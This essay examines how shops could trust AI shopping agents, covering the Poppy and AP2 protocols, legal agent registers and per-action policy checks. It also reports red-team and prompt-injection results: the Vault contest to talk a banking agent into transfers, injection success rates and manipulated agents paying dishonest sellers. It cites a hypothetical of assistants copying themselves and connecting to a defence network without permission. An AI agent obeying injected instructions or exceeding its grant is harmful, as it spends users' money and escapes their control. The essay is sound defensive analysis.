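Even with a signature on every request, the shop would not know which user the agent is acting for or what that user has allowed. Meta and Sierra, a company that builds AI agents for customer service, designed the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", to provide this information. They announced it on 6 October 2026 and published the first draft, version 0.1, three days later. According to the protocol's official site, the problem today is that a company either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the user and do anything the user can do.

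Suppose the running shoes pinch, and the user asks her agent to return them. Under draft 0.1, the agent first fetches a file called poppy.json from the shop's website. The file contains the company's name, sign-in instructions, and a list of ways an agent can deal with the shop, which might be the ordinary web pages, an interface built for software, or a conversation with the shop's own AI agent. The user's agent also checks that the sign-in service named in the file lists this shop among the websites it serves. This check makes it harder for a fake shop to use a real shop's sign-in page.

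The agent can begin as a guest. Guest access may be enough to check whether a product is in stock or to ask about returns, as The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* explains. For example, a guest agent can find out that a shop takes shoes back within 30 days, but it needs access to the user's account to find her order.

She then signs in on the shop's own page, so the agent never handles her password. She chooses what the agent may do. Read-only access would let it look up the order, but it needs write access to arrange the return. The shop issues a short-lived access token, which the agent presents with its next requests. If the agent moves from a conversation to the shop's web pages, it stays in the same session, and the shop can apply her choice on every page. Her permission lasts until she or the shop revokes it.

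The draft also includes a weaker option, which lets the agent sign in with the user's email address and password if the company agrees. The company would know it was dealing with an agent, but the agent provider would still handle the password, and Amazon objected to that as well.

Draft 0.1 had only two levels of access, so write access that lets an agent return a pair of shoes might also let it change the delivery address for the next pair. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, listed finer permissions, payments and push notifications (such as a message to the agent when an order ships) among the things the draft did not cover.

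Version 1.0 improved the permissions. Sierra released it on 13 November and said it was on for everyone who uses Muse, according to *Bret Taylor*, a Sierra page listing posts connected with its co-founder. According to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a company can now define its own permissions. An example in the specification has one permission for seeing orders, another for changing them, and a third for saved addresses. The company can also mark a permission as allowing irreversible changes. The user could therefore let her agent return the shoes without giving it access to her saved address.

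Payments tied to the user's approval, signed approvals and push notifications are still on Poppy's roadmap. A shop that uses Poppy can recognise the agent and its permissions, but Poppy doesn't yet give the shop signed proof that the user approved a particular purchase at $149.95.

More than 100 companies have joined the project. OpenAI was not on the first list of partners but joined three days later, in a group of 35 that also included Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare. Another 60 joined with version 1.0. On 11 October, poppy.md could not find Amazon, Google or Anthropic in any of the announcements.

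A partner may not accept agents yet. Sierra named three companies as live users of version 1.0, but PyTorchKR points out that one of them, the consumer lender Synchrony, was still exploring what to do with it. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings, but an agent can't yet complete a purchase without leaving the conversation. Mercury, which offers banking to businesses and individuals, has gone furthest. Its customers' agents can check balances and request transfers, which Mercury sends only after they pass the account's approval rules. In October, JPMorgan and Bank of America refused to let agents make transfers, so Mercury's experience should help show whether that caution was necessary.

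The technology is also less settled than one would expect of a version 1.0. Sierra says that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically, which would spare small shops the work. PyTorchKR checked three of these stores and Mercury on 17 November and found files written for version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. An agent built only for 1.0 could not use them. Lane (2026) notes in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* that the protocol went through four drafts in a month, so old files are unsurprising. Muse can presumably read both versions.

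Poppy has no central office that tests agents. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a product that adds Poppy to a company's website. The product identifies an agent from a description published by the agent's provider, without requiring the agent to register first. It ties each session token to the agent's key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it. The company then decides which agents to allow. Poppy makes that decision easier to enforce, but a shop still has to judge for itself whether Muse is safe or rely on someone else's opinion.

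### Registers with legal force

Two groups of researchers want the law to tie every agent to a person or company, because a court can't collect damages from a cryptographic key.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user whose AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up her home internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to her home because the agents, working together, connected it to a defence contractor's network without permission. The companies' agents all say they stayed within their instructions, some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

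Their remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. AI agents would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried this certificate.

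A shoe shop that received a certified order could trace it to the owners, and a court could hold them responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the rules that make banks identify their customers.

The proposal includes a public register. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short, so they want legal mandates. A workable mandate would presumably need to require owners to register their agents and businesses to check an agent's certificate before dealing with it. The requirement on businesses matters at least as much, because owners have little reason to register an agent if nobody checks its certificate.

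Arbel and colleagues also want the A-corp to influence the agents themselves. It would own the money and computing power that its agents need, so they would lose something if a court ordered it to pay damages. They would also have a reason to share control only with agents with the same goals. These incentives could matter for agents that pursue their own goals over long periods. They matter much less for a shopping agent that orders size 9 when the user asked for size 8, because it probably made a mistake and wasn't weighing the legal risk, so the useful part of the proposal in that case is the human owner.

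Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that organisations should admit only registered agents. They point out that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to give it.

In their scheme, the most ambitious of these registration proposals, an independent register would link each agent to at least one identified person or company. Each entry would also come with legal rules in a form that software can apply. A separate system would test the agent's actions against those rules as it worked, so the scheme would not rely on registration alone.

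A shop that followed this advice would turn away a user's agent until somebody had registered it. The shop can easily do this when the agent identifies itself as an agent. But an unregistered agent that uses the user's browser and password looks like the user, and the shop may well let it in. The rule would then mostly exclude unregistered agents that identified themselves as agents.

Providers also have a reason to hide, since some websites turn away programs that identify themselves. They will register only if registering benefits them more than staying anonymous. Poppy offers one such benefit, because an agent that can use a shop's software interface doesn't have to click through pages designed for people. A law could also penalize agents that pose as humans, but someone would still have to detect them.

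Blycha and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They list participants outside the framework among its limits and treat testing the framework in practice as an open question.

### What a register cannot know

Suppose Meta registers Muse in October, after Muse has passed a test for prompt injection, and Muse visits the shoe shop in December. A good register could answer some of the shop's questions:

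| What the shop wants to know | What the register can tell it |
| --- | --- |
| Is this really Muse? | Yes, if the request has a valid signature |
| Whom can the shop sue? | The company or person whose identity the register verified |
| Can Muse resist hidden instructions? | How it did in October, on the instructions in the test |
| Has Meta changed the model since then? | Only if Meta has to report changes |
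| What did the user ask for today? | Nothing |
| What has Muse read today? | Nothing |

Updates are the most awkward case. Meta could replace the model behind Muse without changing Muse's name or keys. The new model might resist hidden instructions better or worse than the old one, and nobody could tell which from the October test. The register could require a new test after every change, but providers also adjust an agent's standing instructions, tools and filters. Testing after each adjustment would turn a one-time check into a continual one.

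A more practical rule would require a new test when the provider changes the model or gives the agent a new power, such as the ability to pay. The rule would still depend on the provider to report changes honestly. The provider could also misjudge which changes matter, since a small edit to an agent's instructions might make the agent more willing to trust what it reads.

An agent that passed in October might later obey a hidden instruction that no tester thought of, even if it hasn't been updated. A check at registration can still keep out agents that fail easy tests, so it should reduce how often agents obey such instructions.

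A check at registration is even less able to capture the user's instructions. Her $150 limit may apply for only one afternoon, so a record made in October can't contain it. The shop would need a mandate or a check on the order itself to learn of the limit.

### Striking an agent off

Problems that appear after registration are less serious if someone can cancel the registration quickly. Under Poppy, the user can withdraw her agent's access to the shoe shop without changing her password, and the shop can withdraw it too. Either decision applies only to that shop, so if she has also connected the agent to her airline account, she has to revoke that access separately. The protocol doesn't appear to have a common list from which anyone could remove a bad agent.

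Web Bot Auth offers slightly wider control. If a provider's private key leaks, the provider can remove the matching public key from its website. Shops will then reject signatures made with the stolen key, although a shop that relies on a saved copy of the public key will keep accepting them until it updates the copy. The curator of a list can also drop a provider, but this affects only the shops that use that list.

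A central register's decisions could reach every shop at once, so its mistakes would do more harm. Suppose a researcher reports a serious flaw in Muse on a Friday evening. If the register removes Muse immediately, some users will lose their agent halfway through rebooking a cancelled flight. If it waits until Monday, thieves will have the weekend to exploit the flaw. The register might also receive false reports, perhaps from a competitor, and would have little time to check them.

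A register could reduce an agent's powers before removing it. Muse could keep read-only access over the weekend while Meta worked on the flaw, and Meta could appeal if it thought the report was wrong. Shops would need to recognise the reduced status, so the register would have to publish each agent's status along with its name.

Giving each copy of an agent its own identity would also make revocation more precise. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft of another standard, gives every running copy its own identifier and signing key. A shop could then block a copy hijacked by a hidden instruction without blocking other users' copies. Blocking individual copies would be little help against a flaw in the model they all share.

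Blycha and colleagues call revocation a "legal kill switch" because it would end the agent's legal authority to act. Revocation would not necessarily stop the software, which could still sign in to a shop with a saved password.

### Returning under a new name

A provider that loses its registration can try again under another name. If registering again requires only a web domain and a new set of keys, it might cost $10 and take an afternoon. Company registers have long had the same trouble with directors who abandon a business and its debts and then start another.

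A register that verifies the people behind each provider is harder to fool, because it would show the same person behind both names. That person could still buy an existing company or ask a friend to sign the forms. The A-corp has this weakness too, since an owner could let one A-corp fail and set up another unless the register refused her.

The register could also make it harder for a dishonest provider to start again under a new name. A new provider might have to pay a deposit that it would lose if the register struck it off. Or its agent might be limited to purchases under $50 until it had gone six months without serious complaints. A dishonest provider would then have to pay or wait each time it changed its name. Honest newcomers would also have to do so, which is a drawback, but only once.

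This is hardly a concern with Meta, because users would notice if it renamed Muse. It matters most with little-known providers, which are also the ones a small shop most needs a register to help it judge.

### Small developers and open-source agents

Registration tends to favour big providers, as the card networks' rules do, but the technical part need not be difficult. Under the IETF's AAuth draft, a developer establishes an agent's identity with a web domain, a published description and a set of keys, and needs "no portal, no bilateral agreement, no shared secret". A student could probably set this up in a weekend.

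Getting shops to accept the agent is harder. The student can prove that a request comes from her software, but a shop that has never heard of the software may still refuse the request. If the register requires a security test or a deposit, it could charge according to a provider's size and pay for tests of free software. The register would need money for this, perhaps from the shops and banks that use its results.

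Anyone can change the code of an open-source agent, so a test of the original version is weak evidence about a copy in which someone has removed the spending limit. It would also be unfair to hold the developer responsible for everyone who downloads the agent, because she has no control over them.

The person who runs the agent is probably the better one to register. Help Net Security's *Proof's x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) describes a way to do this without a single central register. A website requests proof about the person the agent represents, such as a verified identity or age. The agent presents a credential, and the website's operator decides whether to trust its issuer. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home could then take responsibility for it herself, even if no company did.

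She would give up some privacy, though the protocol's developer, Proof, says its credentials can confirm that someone is verified without revealing her full identity record. A shop that later wanted to sue her would still need some way to learn her name. Proof sells digital identities, so it would benefit if websites asked for them more often than they need to.

A shop selling shoes doesn't need to know who is responsible for an agent that is only looking at them. In an example on the official Poppy site, a hotel lets any agent search for rooms. The hotel shows an agent the user's reservations only after she signs in, and it requires her approval before the agent books. Under such a policy, an unregistered agent could search for rooms, and its user could make the booking herself.

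## Checking each action before it takes effect

A user who tells her agent to buy running shoes for up to $150 has not allowed it to buy a $900 watch. But the registered agent could place either order with the same signature and from the same account. Supporters of action checks therefore want someone to compare each proposed action with what the user allowed, just before the action takes effect.

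They argue that permission is always for a particular action, so whether an agent "may shop" for the user is too vague a question to answer. Once the agent proposes to buy one pair of shoes in size 8 from a named shop for $138, a simple program can compare the proposal with the user's instructions. Nobody could have made this comparison when the agent registered, because she hadn't asked for shoes yet.

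An action check also doesn't require anyone to trust the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it relies on limits that hold even when an agent has gone wrong. If the agent proposes to spend $162 and that is over the limit, the check blocks the order whether a seller hijacked the agent or the agent misread the price. AP2's *Agent Authorization* argues that even a well-behaved agent is unpredictable enough to need tighter limits than a system would normally place on a person.

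Luitel proposes that the agent provider turn each customer's request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes and buy nothing". The customer would approve these limits, and the retailer would check the order against them at checkout. In cases like the shirt that an agent bought against instructions, a ban on buying would stop the order even though the agent still had general access to the customer's account.

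### A principle from 1975

In 1975, when many people often shared one computer, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its design principles, "complete mediation", requires a system to check every access to every object. A program that opened a file on Monday has to pass the check again to open it on Tuesday.

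Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Registration similarly relies on an old result when a shop admits Muse in December because it passed a test in October.

Another of their principles is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Under that principle, an agent told to buy shoes can't buy a watch, even if nobody thought to forbid watches.

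These principles are harder to apply to shopping than to files. An operating system can record exactly who may read which file, while a request like "Get me some decent running shoes" is much harder to turn into a rule. An action check can enforce only the parts of a request that someone has written as rules.

### Allow, deny or escalate

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes an action check for AI agents as a function. It runs before every tool call that the agent makes:

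authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the proposed action, with details such as the amount and the recipient. P is the agent's "passport", a signed credential that states who the agent is, what kinds of action it may take, and within what limits. Π is the policy, a set of rules for each kind of action. The function returns D, a decision to allow the action, deny it, or escalate it to a person, and L, a signed log entry.

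Suppose the agent proposes to pay $138. The function first checks that the passport is active and covers payments. It then finds the rules for payments, which may require that someone has verified the agent's owner to a certain standard, for example by checking a government-issued ID. It applies each rule, such as one that refuses any amount above the passport's limit. If the payment breaks a rule, the function denies it. If the payment passes but the passport requires approval, the function escalates it. Otherwise, the function allows the payment.

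Uchibeke requires five properties of such a function:

- It is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. No language model takes part.
- It is complete, so every valid set of inputs gets a decision.
- It fails closed, which means that it denies the action if the passport is invalid or the policy is unavailable.
- Nothing can bypass it, so the action runs only if the decision is to allow it.
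- It leaves a signed record of every decision for auditors.

Deterministic rules are the main defence against prompt injection, because injected text cannot change how a program compares two numbers. However, the rules have to be simple. They can compare amounts and look things up in lists, but a rule such as "allow this if her manager approved it and the amount is below the 30-day average" is hard to express.

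The fourth property is the hardest to guarantee, because it depends on the agent's software calling the function every time. An attacker who controls that software can skip the check. Browser agents raise another problem. They may propose only to "click here", and the function can't apply a spending limit unless the request shows that the click places an order. Uchibeke describes a system called ceLLMate that deals with this by translating a browser's requests into meaningful actions. It blocked all 12 simulated prompt injections in its test, an encouraging result from a small sample.

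An action check can also block actions that a sandbox would allow. A sandbox is a sealed environment that limits which files and websites an agent can reach. If the agent may use a payment service but has a $100 limit, a sandbox will let it send a $500 charge to that service. The action check will stop the charge, but it can't contain an agent that has bypassed it. Uchibeke recommends using both.

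Escalation, one of the three outcomes, did not yet work in Uchibeke's own software when the paper came out in March 2026. The algorithm as written also escalates according to a single setting in the passport, so it would need another rule to let a user escalate only purchases over $100.

### A contest with a $5,000 prize

Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the function in a public contest called Vault. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it should not make. A leading language model handled the conversation, and a separate policy engine checked each transfer the model requested. By March 2026 the contest had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions by the engine.

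The contest had five levels. At the first, the policy set high limits and allowed almost any recipient. Participants made 788 attempts, and 588 (74.6%) succeeded. The engine made no decision in 202 of the attempts, mostly because the model declined to request a transfer. Seven of the successes came before the engine was fully connected. At the fifth level, the policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0. All 879 attempts failed, so nobody won the $5,000.

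The contest shows that fooling the model is not always enough to move money. In several sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the engine still blocked it.

The result with a $0 limit does not show that the engine can distinguish good transfers from bad ones. That limit would have blocked honest transfers too, and the paper reports no honest transfers. The 74.6% is equally weak evidence against action checks, because the first level's policy permitted nearly everything.

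Success rates for the three middle levels would be more informative, since their policies presumably allowed only some transfers, but the paper gives rates only for the first and fifth levels. The published totals imply that about 500 of the engine's 1,940 decisions at the middle levels were denials. Participants also chose which levels to attempt, and they mostly used persuasion rather than technical attacks. Uchibeke acknowledges both limits and discloses having founded the company that runs the contest.

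Uchibeke also cites a test in which PCAS, a similar system by other researchers, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. That result is probably closer than a perfect score to what a check can achieve when the agent also has useful work to do.

### How AP2 ties a mandate to one cart

AP2 applies action checks to shopping and divides them among several companies. The user gives permission through mandates, in two stages. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase before the agent has found something to buy, and a closed mandate approves one particular cart.

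Suppose the user wants her agent to buy the shoes while she is at work. In the morning she approves two open mandates. The first, for the shop, lists the pairs she would accept, the shops she would buy from, and a quantity of one. The second, for the payment companies, sets a maximum of $150. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. Her agent drafts the mandates, but she reads and approves them on a "trusted surface", AP2's term for a screen that no language model controls.

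Later the agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of it showing one pair in size 8 for $138. The agent's software computes a hash of this record, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the price. The software puts the hash into two closed mandates, one for the cart and one for the payment, and signs them with the agent's private key.

The supplier of the card details then confirms that $138 is within her limit and releases a payment token. The shop confirms that the hash matches its current cart and that the shoes are on her list. Finally, the shop's payment processor confirms that the token is for this checkout, and the order goes through.

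Now suppose express delivery raises the total to $162. The hash in the closed mandates no longer matches the cart, so the agent has to prepare new ones. The supplier of the card details compares $162 with the $150 limit and refuses to release a token. The shop or the supplier can also bring the user back to approve the new cart, which would be sensible if she is happy to pay $12 over the limit.

Mandates work best for specific purchases. AP2's documentation gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", which the shop can match to an exact product code. A request for "good running shoes" doesn't identify one product, so the agent has to list acceptable pairs for the user to approve. A short list gives a dishonest seller few ways to steer the agent, but the user has to do much of the shopping herself.

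A hidden instruction can still influence a purchase before anyone signs. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied version 0.2 of AP2, which Google released in April 2026. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight as high risk in at least one type of setup, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Their main conclusion is that valid signatures don't guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because the mandates don't protect the product pages and messages that shape the cart. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 and ran the attacks on a system they built themselves, so their results show that the attacks are possible but give little indication of how often they would happen.

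### Ten pairs at $140

Suppose the agent places ten orders, each for one $140 pair of shoes. Each order passes a $150 limit, but together they cost the user $1,400. Checking each order on its own can't catch this, so the check needs to include a running total.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a budget for mandates that an agent may use more than once. If the agent has already spent *S* and the next order costs *x*, the order passes only if *S* + *x* is no more than the budget. Suppose the user wants shoes for herself and her daughter, so she keeps the $150 limit on each order and adds a budget of $300:

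| Order | Price | Within the $150 limit? | Total if it goes through | Within the $300 budget? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $140 | Yes | $140 | Yes |
| Second | $140 | Yes | $280 | Yes |
| Third | $140 | Yes | $420 | No |

The third order and the other seven fail. A mandate can also limit the agent's purchases, for example to one a month and 12 in total.

The first version of Uchibeke's system judged each action separately and kept no running total, so it is unclear how it would have enforced the $25,000 daily cap listed in the paper's example passport. Uchibeke acknowledged that an attacker could split a large payment into small ones, and planned to add running totals in the next version.

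AP2 protects the user less well when she wants only one pair. An agent must not approve a second cart under the same mandate unless it has received a rejection of the first. AP2 relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though it treats agents as potential attackers. The card-detail suppliers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol doesn't require them to. The documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it, so that the language model can't sign a second one. This is a good remedy, but the user still depends on her agent's provider to build it.

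*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan et al., 2026) had already reported related flaws in the protocol's first version that let someone reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction. Lan and colleagues proposed that the system check a mandate's context when the agent uses it and accept each mandate only once.

Keeping a total is harder when orders arrive together. Suppose $150 of the budget remains and the agent sends two $140 orders in the same second. Two computers could both read the balance as $150 and approve both orders. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol from the identity company ChainIT that prevents this by reserving money before it approves a payment. The first order would reserve $140, leaving only $10, too little for the second. In the paper's example, two requests for $4,000 arrive when a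 company's agent has $5,000 left for the month, and only one succeeds.

After reserving the money, the protocol issues a credential for that one payment. The credential contains a hash of the payer, the recipient, the amount and other details, and it expires within seconds or minutes. The software that submits the payment recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction and then uses up the credential. A thief who copied the credential couldn't use it a second time or redirect the money to another account.

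The protocol also requires payment software that submits an order and gets no response to find out what happened to the first payment before it tries again. Otherwise, a slow connection could cause the software to buy the user's shoes twice.

If a payment exceeds the agent's limit, a person with the right authority can approve it, but the approval doesn't raise the limit for the next payment. If a user approved the $162 cart, the agent's limit would still be $150 the next day.

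Blackburn and colleagues, who work for ChainIT, describe the design and give worked examples but report no test of it. Most of the examples concern companies paying invoices, where the sums are large and several employees may need to approve a payment, so a shoe shop probably needs something simpler.

### Who can run the check

The agent provider can check an order before anyone else sees it. The provider has the user's exact words, and it can also check actions that involve no payment, such as sending the user's address to a stranger. But a shop that relies on this check has to trust that the provider ran it properly. The provider also can't count purchases that the user makes directly or through another company's agent.

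The shop sees the final cart, including delivery and tax, but it needs a mandate or a similar record to compare the total with her limit. If the agent buys ten pairs from ten shops, each shop sees only its own sale. A shop also makes money when the order goes through, so it has less reason than the user to look for a problem.

The card issuer is better placed to notice the ten pairs because it sees charges from every shop, but it usually sees the merchant and the amount, not the product. If the agent splits the orders equally between two cards from different banks, each bank sees $700 of spending. A wallet that supplies both cards could track the full total. None of these payment companies would see the agent change the delivery address on an account.

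AP2 sensibly splits the check among the companies, giving each the part it can judge. The shop checks the shoes against the user's list, and the payment companies check the price against her limit. The shop also doesn't have to learn her limit, which helps her because a shop that knew she would pay $150 might be less likely to offer her the shoes for $138.

Splitting the check among companies also leaves gaps. Jiang and colleagues found cases in which every company's check succeeded but the purchase still differed from what the user had authorised. The same would happen with the ten orders if each company enforced the $150 limit and assumed that another was tracking the total.

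### What the check can miss

A purchase can satisfy every rule and still be useless. A legal alert on Mondaq describes an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as the user specified. The connection leaves her one hour to clear customs and check her bags again. She could add a rule about connections before her next trip, but she can't anticipate everything that might make a ticket useless.

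People can also write the rules badly. AP2's instructions for payment mandates ask for the maximum as a whole number of cents, but an example on the same page gives 100.50. If the limit were $150, a program that read 150 as cents would refuse the shoes, and one that read 15000 as dollars would let the agent spend $15,000. Luitel suggests keeping the user's original request alongside the rule, so that investigators can later tell whether someone translated it wrongly.

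A second language model could judge some of what the rules leave out. It could read the user's request and notice that she is training for a marathon but the agent has put fashion trainers in the cart. But this model can also make mistakes, and a product page that misleads the agent might mislead it too. Developers can remove the randomness from its answers so that the same input always gets the same verdict, but Uchibeke points out that an attacker could still find wording that produces the wrong verdict.

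Adding a model to the fixed limits would therefore be safer than replacing them with one. If the model can refuse or escalate an order but can't approve one that breaks the $150 limit, an attacker who fools it can do no more than the limit already allowed. The model might still refuse good orders, which would make the agent less useful.

Conditions can also change between the check and the purchase, which programmers call the "time of check to time of use" problem. AP2's hash and ChainIT's credential deal with changes to the order, such as a higher price or a different recipient, but the user might withdraw her permission just after a company has checked it. Blackburn and colleagues would check the permission again immediately before payment. They require a live lookup for risky payments but accept a recent saved record for routine ones, so a withdrawn permission can still work for a short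 time.

Some changes happen without any of these companies finding out. If the user sees a pair she likes on her way home and buys it with cash, her mandate stays valid and the agent's $138 order passes every check. AP2 recommends keeping an open mandate valid only for as long as the agent needs to finish its task. This makes an unwanted second pair less likely, but it helps less when the agent has to wait several weeks for a sale.

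## Does the danger lie in the agent or in the action?

Whether a register or an action check does more good depends on where failures come from. If some agents are reliably safer than others, a register can separate them before they shop. But if the same agent buys the right shoes on one page and worthless ones on the next, its registration does little to predict whether the next order will be sound, and someone has to check each order.

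Experiments can test whether the danger lies in the agent or in the action by changing the agent while keeping the shop the same, or by changing the page the agent sees while keeping the agent the same. Two studies from 2025 did both.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. An AI model looked at a screenshot of the page and chose one product. The researchers randomly varied the products' prices, ratings, badges and positions to see which affected its choice.

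Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, simulated a whole market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Some agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors for invented customers, while others answered for the businesses. The customers' agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

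The models in both studies are at least a year old, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the rates below are poor estimates of how often a current agent fails. They are more useful for comparing the two sources of failure.

### Agents differ, but not on one scale

When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to stay within a budget or to buy a certain colour or brand, the newest models they tested almost never failed. The agents differed much more when they had to notice something for themselves. In one test, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it, while GPT-4.1 missed it about 15% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7%, and GPT-4o 71.7%. An agent picking at random from eight products would miss it 87.5% of the time.

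Bansal and colleagues found even larger differences when businesses tried to manipulate the agents. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Others used prompt injection, in a basic or a stronger form. These tactics barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. The fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

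A register would have been valuable in that market, because a tester could have run the same attacks beforehand and kept the three weakest models from handling anyone's money.

However, the agents that did well on one test often did badly on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, but in some conditions it always accepted the first offer it received. All the models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. A business could therefore win customers by replying quickly, even if a better offer was on its way.

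GPT-4o was easy to hijack, but it handled a long list of search results best. When the researchers increased the list from three results to 100, the total benefit to GPT-4o's customers (the value of what they got, minus the price) fell by 4.3%. It fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers had set to minimal reasoning.

So a register that gave each agent a single grade would mislead people. A bank mostly needs to know whether an agent resists hidden instructions, while a user who wants the cheapest contractor also needs to know whether it waits for a second offer. A register could publish a separate result for each behavior, as long as shops and users understood which results mattered to them.

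### The same agent on a different page

Allouah and colleagues also measured how much a listing's details influence each agent. The table starts from a product that an agent would choose 10% of the time, and gives the new rate after one change to its listing:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
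| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

In the first two rows, the agents' rates differ by at most five percentage points. But each agent's rate varies by at least 12 points across the pages, and Gemini's varies by almost 35.

A product's position on the page matters too. The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, which gives each product a score *U* and says that the chance of an agent choosing product *j* is

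P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplies the product's weight by exp(1.224), or about 3.4. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, being in the top row multiplies the weight by only 1.4. The column also has an effect. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often.

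Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Similar effects appeared when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so the layout of the web page was not the cause.

Sellers can take advantage of such habits without breaking any rules. In another experiment, a second AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, with instructions not to invent features. This had no statistically significant effect in three quarters of the combinations of product and agent, but it often had a large effect in the rest. One rewritten description raised a phone cover's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices by 23.6 percentage points.

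The experiments show that what an agent buys depends heavily on text and layout that the seller or the shop controls. Testing an agent on one set of pages would therefore reveal only part of what it does on others. The experiments don't show that an agent with a clear instruction would steal or overspend. The researchers had told the agents only to use their best judgement, and choosing a product from the top row is hardly dangerous.

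Updates can change these habits too. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

### How often hidden instructions work

Prompt injection is the hardest case for a register, because the attacker chooses what the agent reads. Bansal and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which mostly ignored manipulation, was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger form of prompt injection in the restaurant market.

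Their attacks used fixed text, but a real attacker can keep trying. In August 2025 Anthropic tested an early version of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, on 123 attack cases. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with further safeguards and an attacker that adapted its attempts. Anthropic said that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

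The two tests differed, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount. The August result is easier to interpret. The safeguards roughly halved the rate, which suggests that a register should assess the whole product, including its filters and limits, not just the model's name.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model, also describes a harder test by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. An attacker given ten attempts succeeded at least once about a third of the time, and one given 100 attempts did so just over 60% of the time.

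If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The real figure was much lower, which suggests that the model was nearly impossible to fool in some situations and fairly easy to fool in others. An average rate doesn't show this difference, and an attacker will look for the easy situations.

Anthropic reported these figures for its own product and has released newer models since. An independent register could run the same attacks on every company's agent, which would make the results easier to compare.

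Research on payment protocols covers where prompt injection gets in more than how often it works. Aviv and colleagues counted eleven places where someone could attack a purchase under AP2. They discuss entry points including messages from other agents and the tools an agent calls. An agent that passes every test of its own behaviour could still receive false information from one of these.

### One failure in 2,000 actions

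Even a low failure rate adds up when an agent does a lot. Suppose that 1 action in 2,000 goes wrong, and that each failure is independent of the others. This rate is invented, but it makes the arithmetic easy. If the agent takes 25 actions to buy a pair of shoes, such as opening pages and filling in forms, it will take 500 actions in 20 shopping trips. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

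or about 22%.

An agent that failed once in 20,000 actions would have a 2.5% chance of failing at least once over the same 20 trips. A register that admitted this agent and rejected the first would prevent most of the failures without anyone having to check individual orders, which is the best argument for judging the agent.

The two agents are hard to tell apart. A tester who watched the worse agent take 500 actions would see no failures 78% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 2,000 actions, the tester would need to see about 6,000 actions in a row without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000. Software can run tests that long, but the test pages would also have to resemble the ones the agent encounters later, including pages that attackers haven't written yet.

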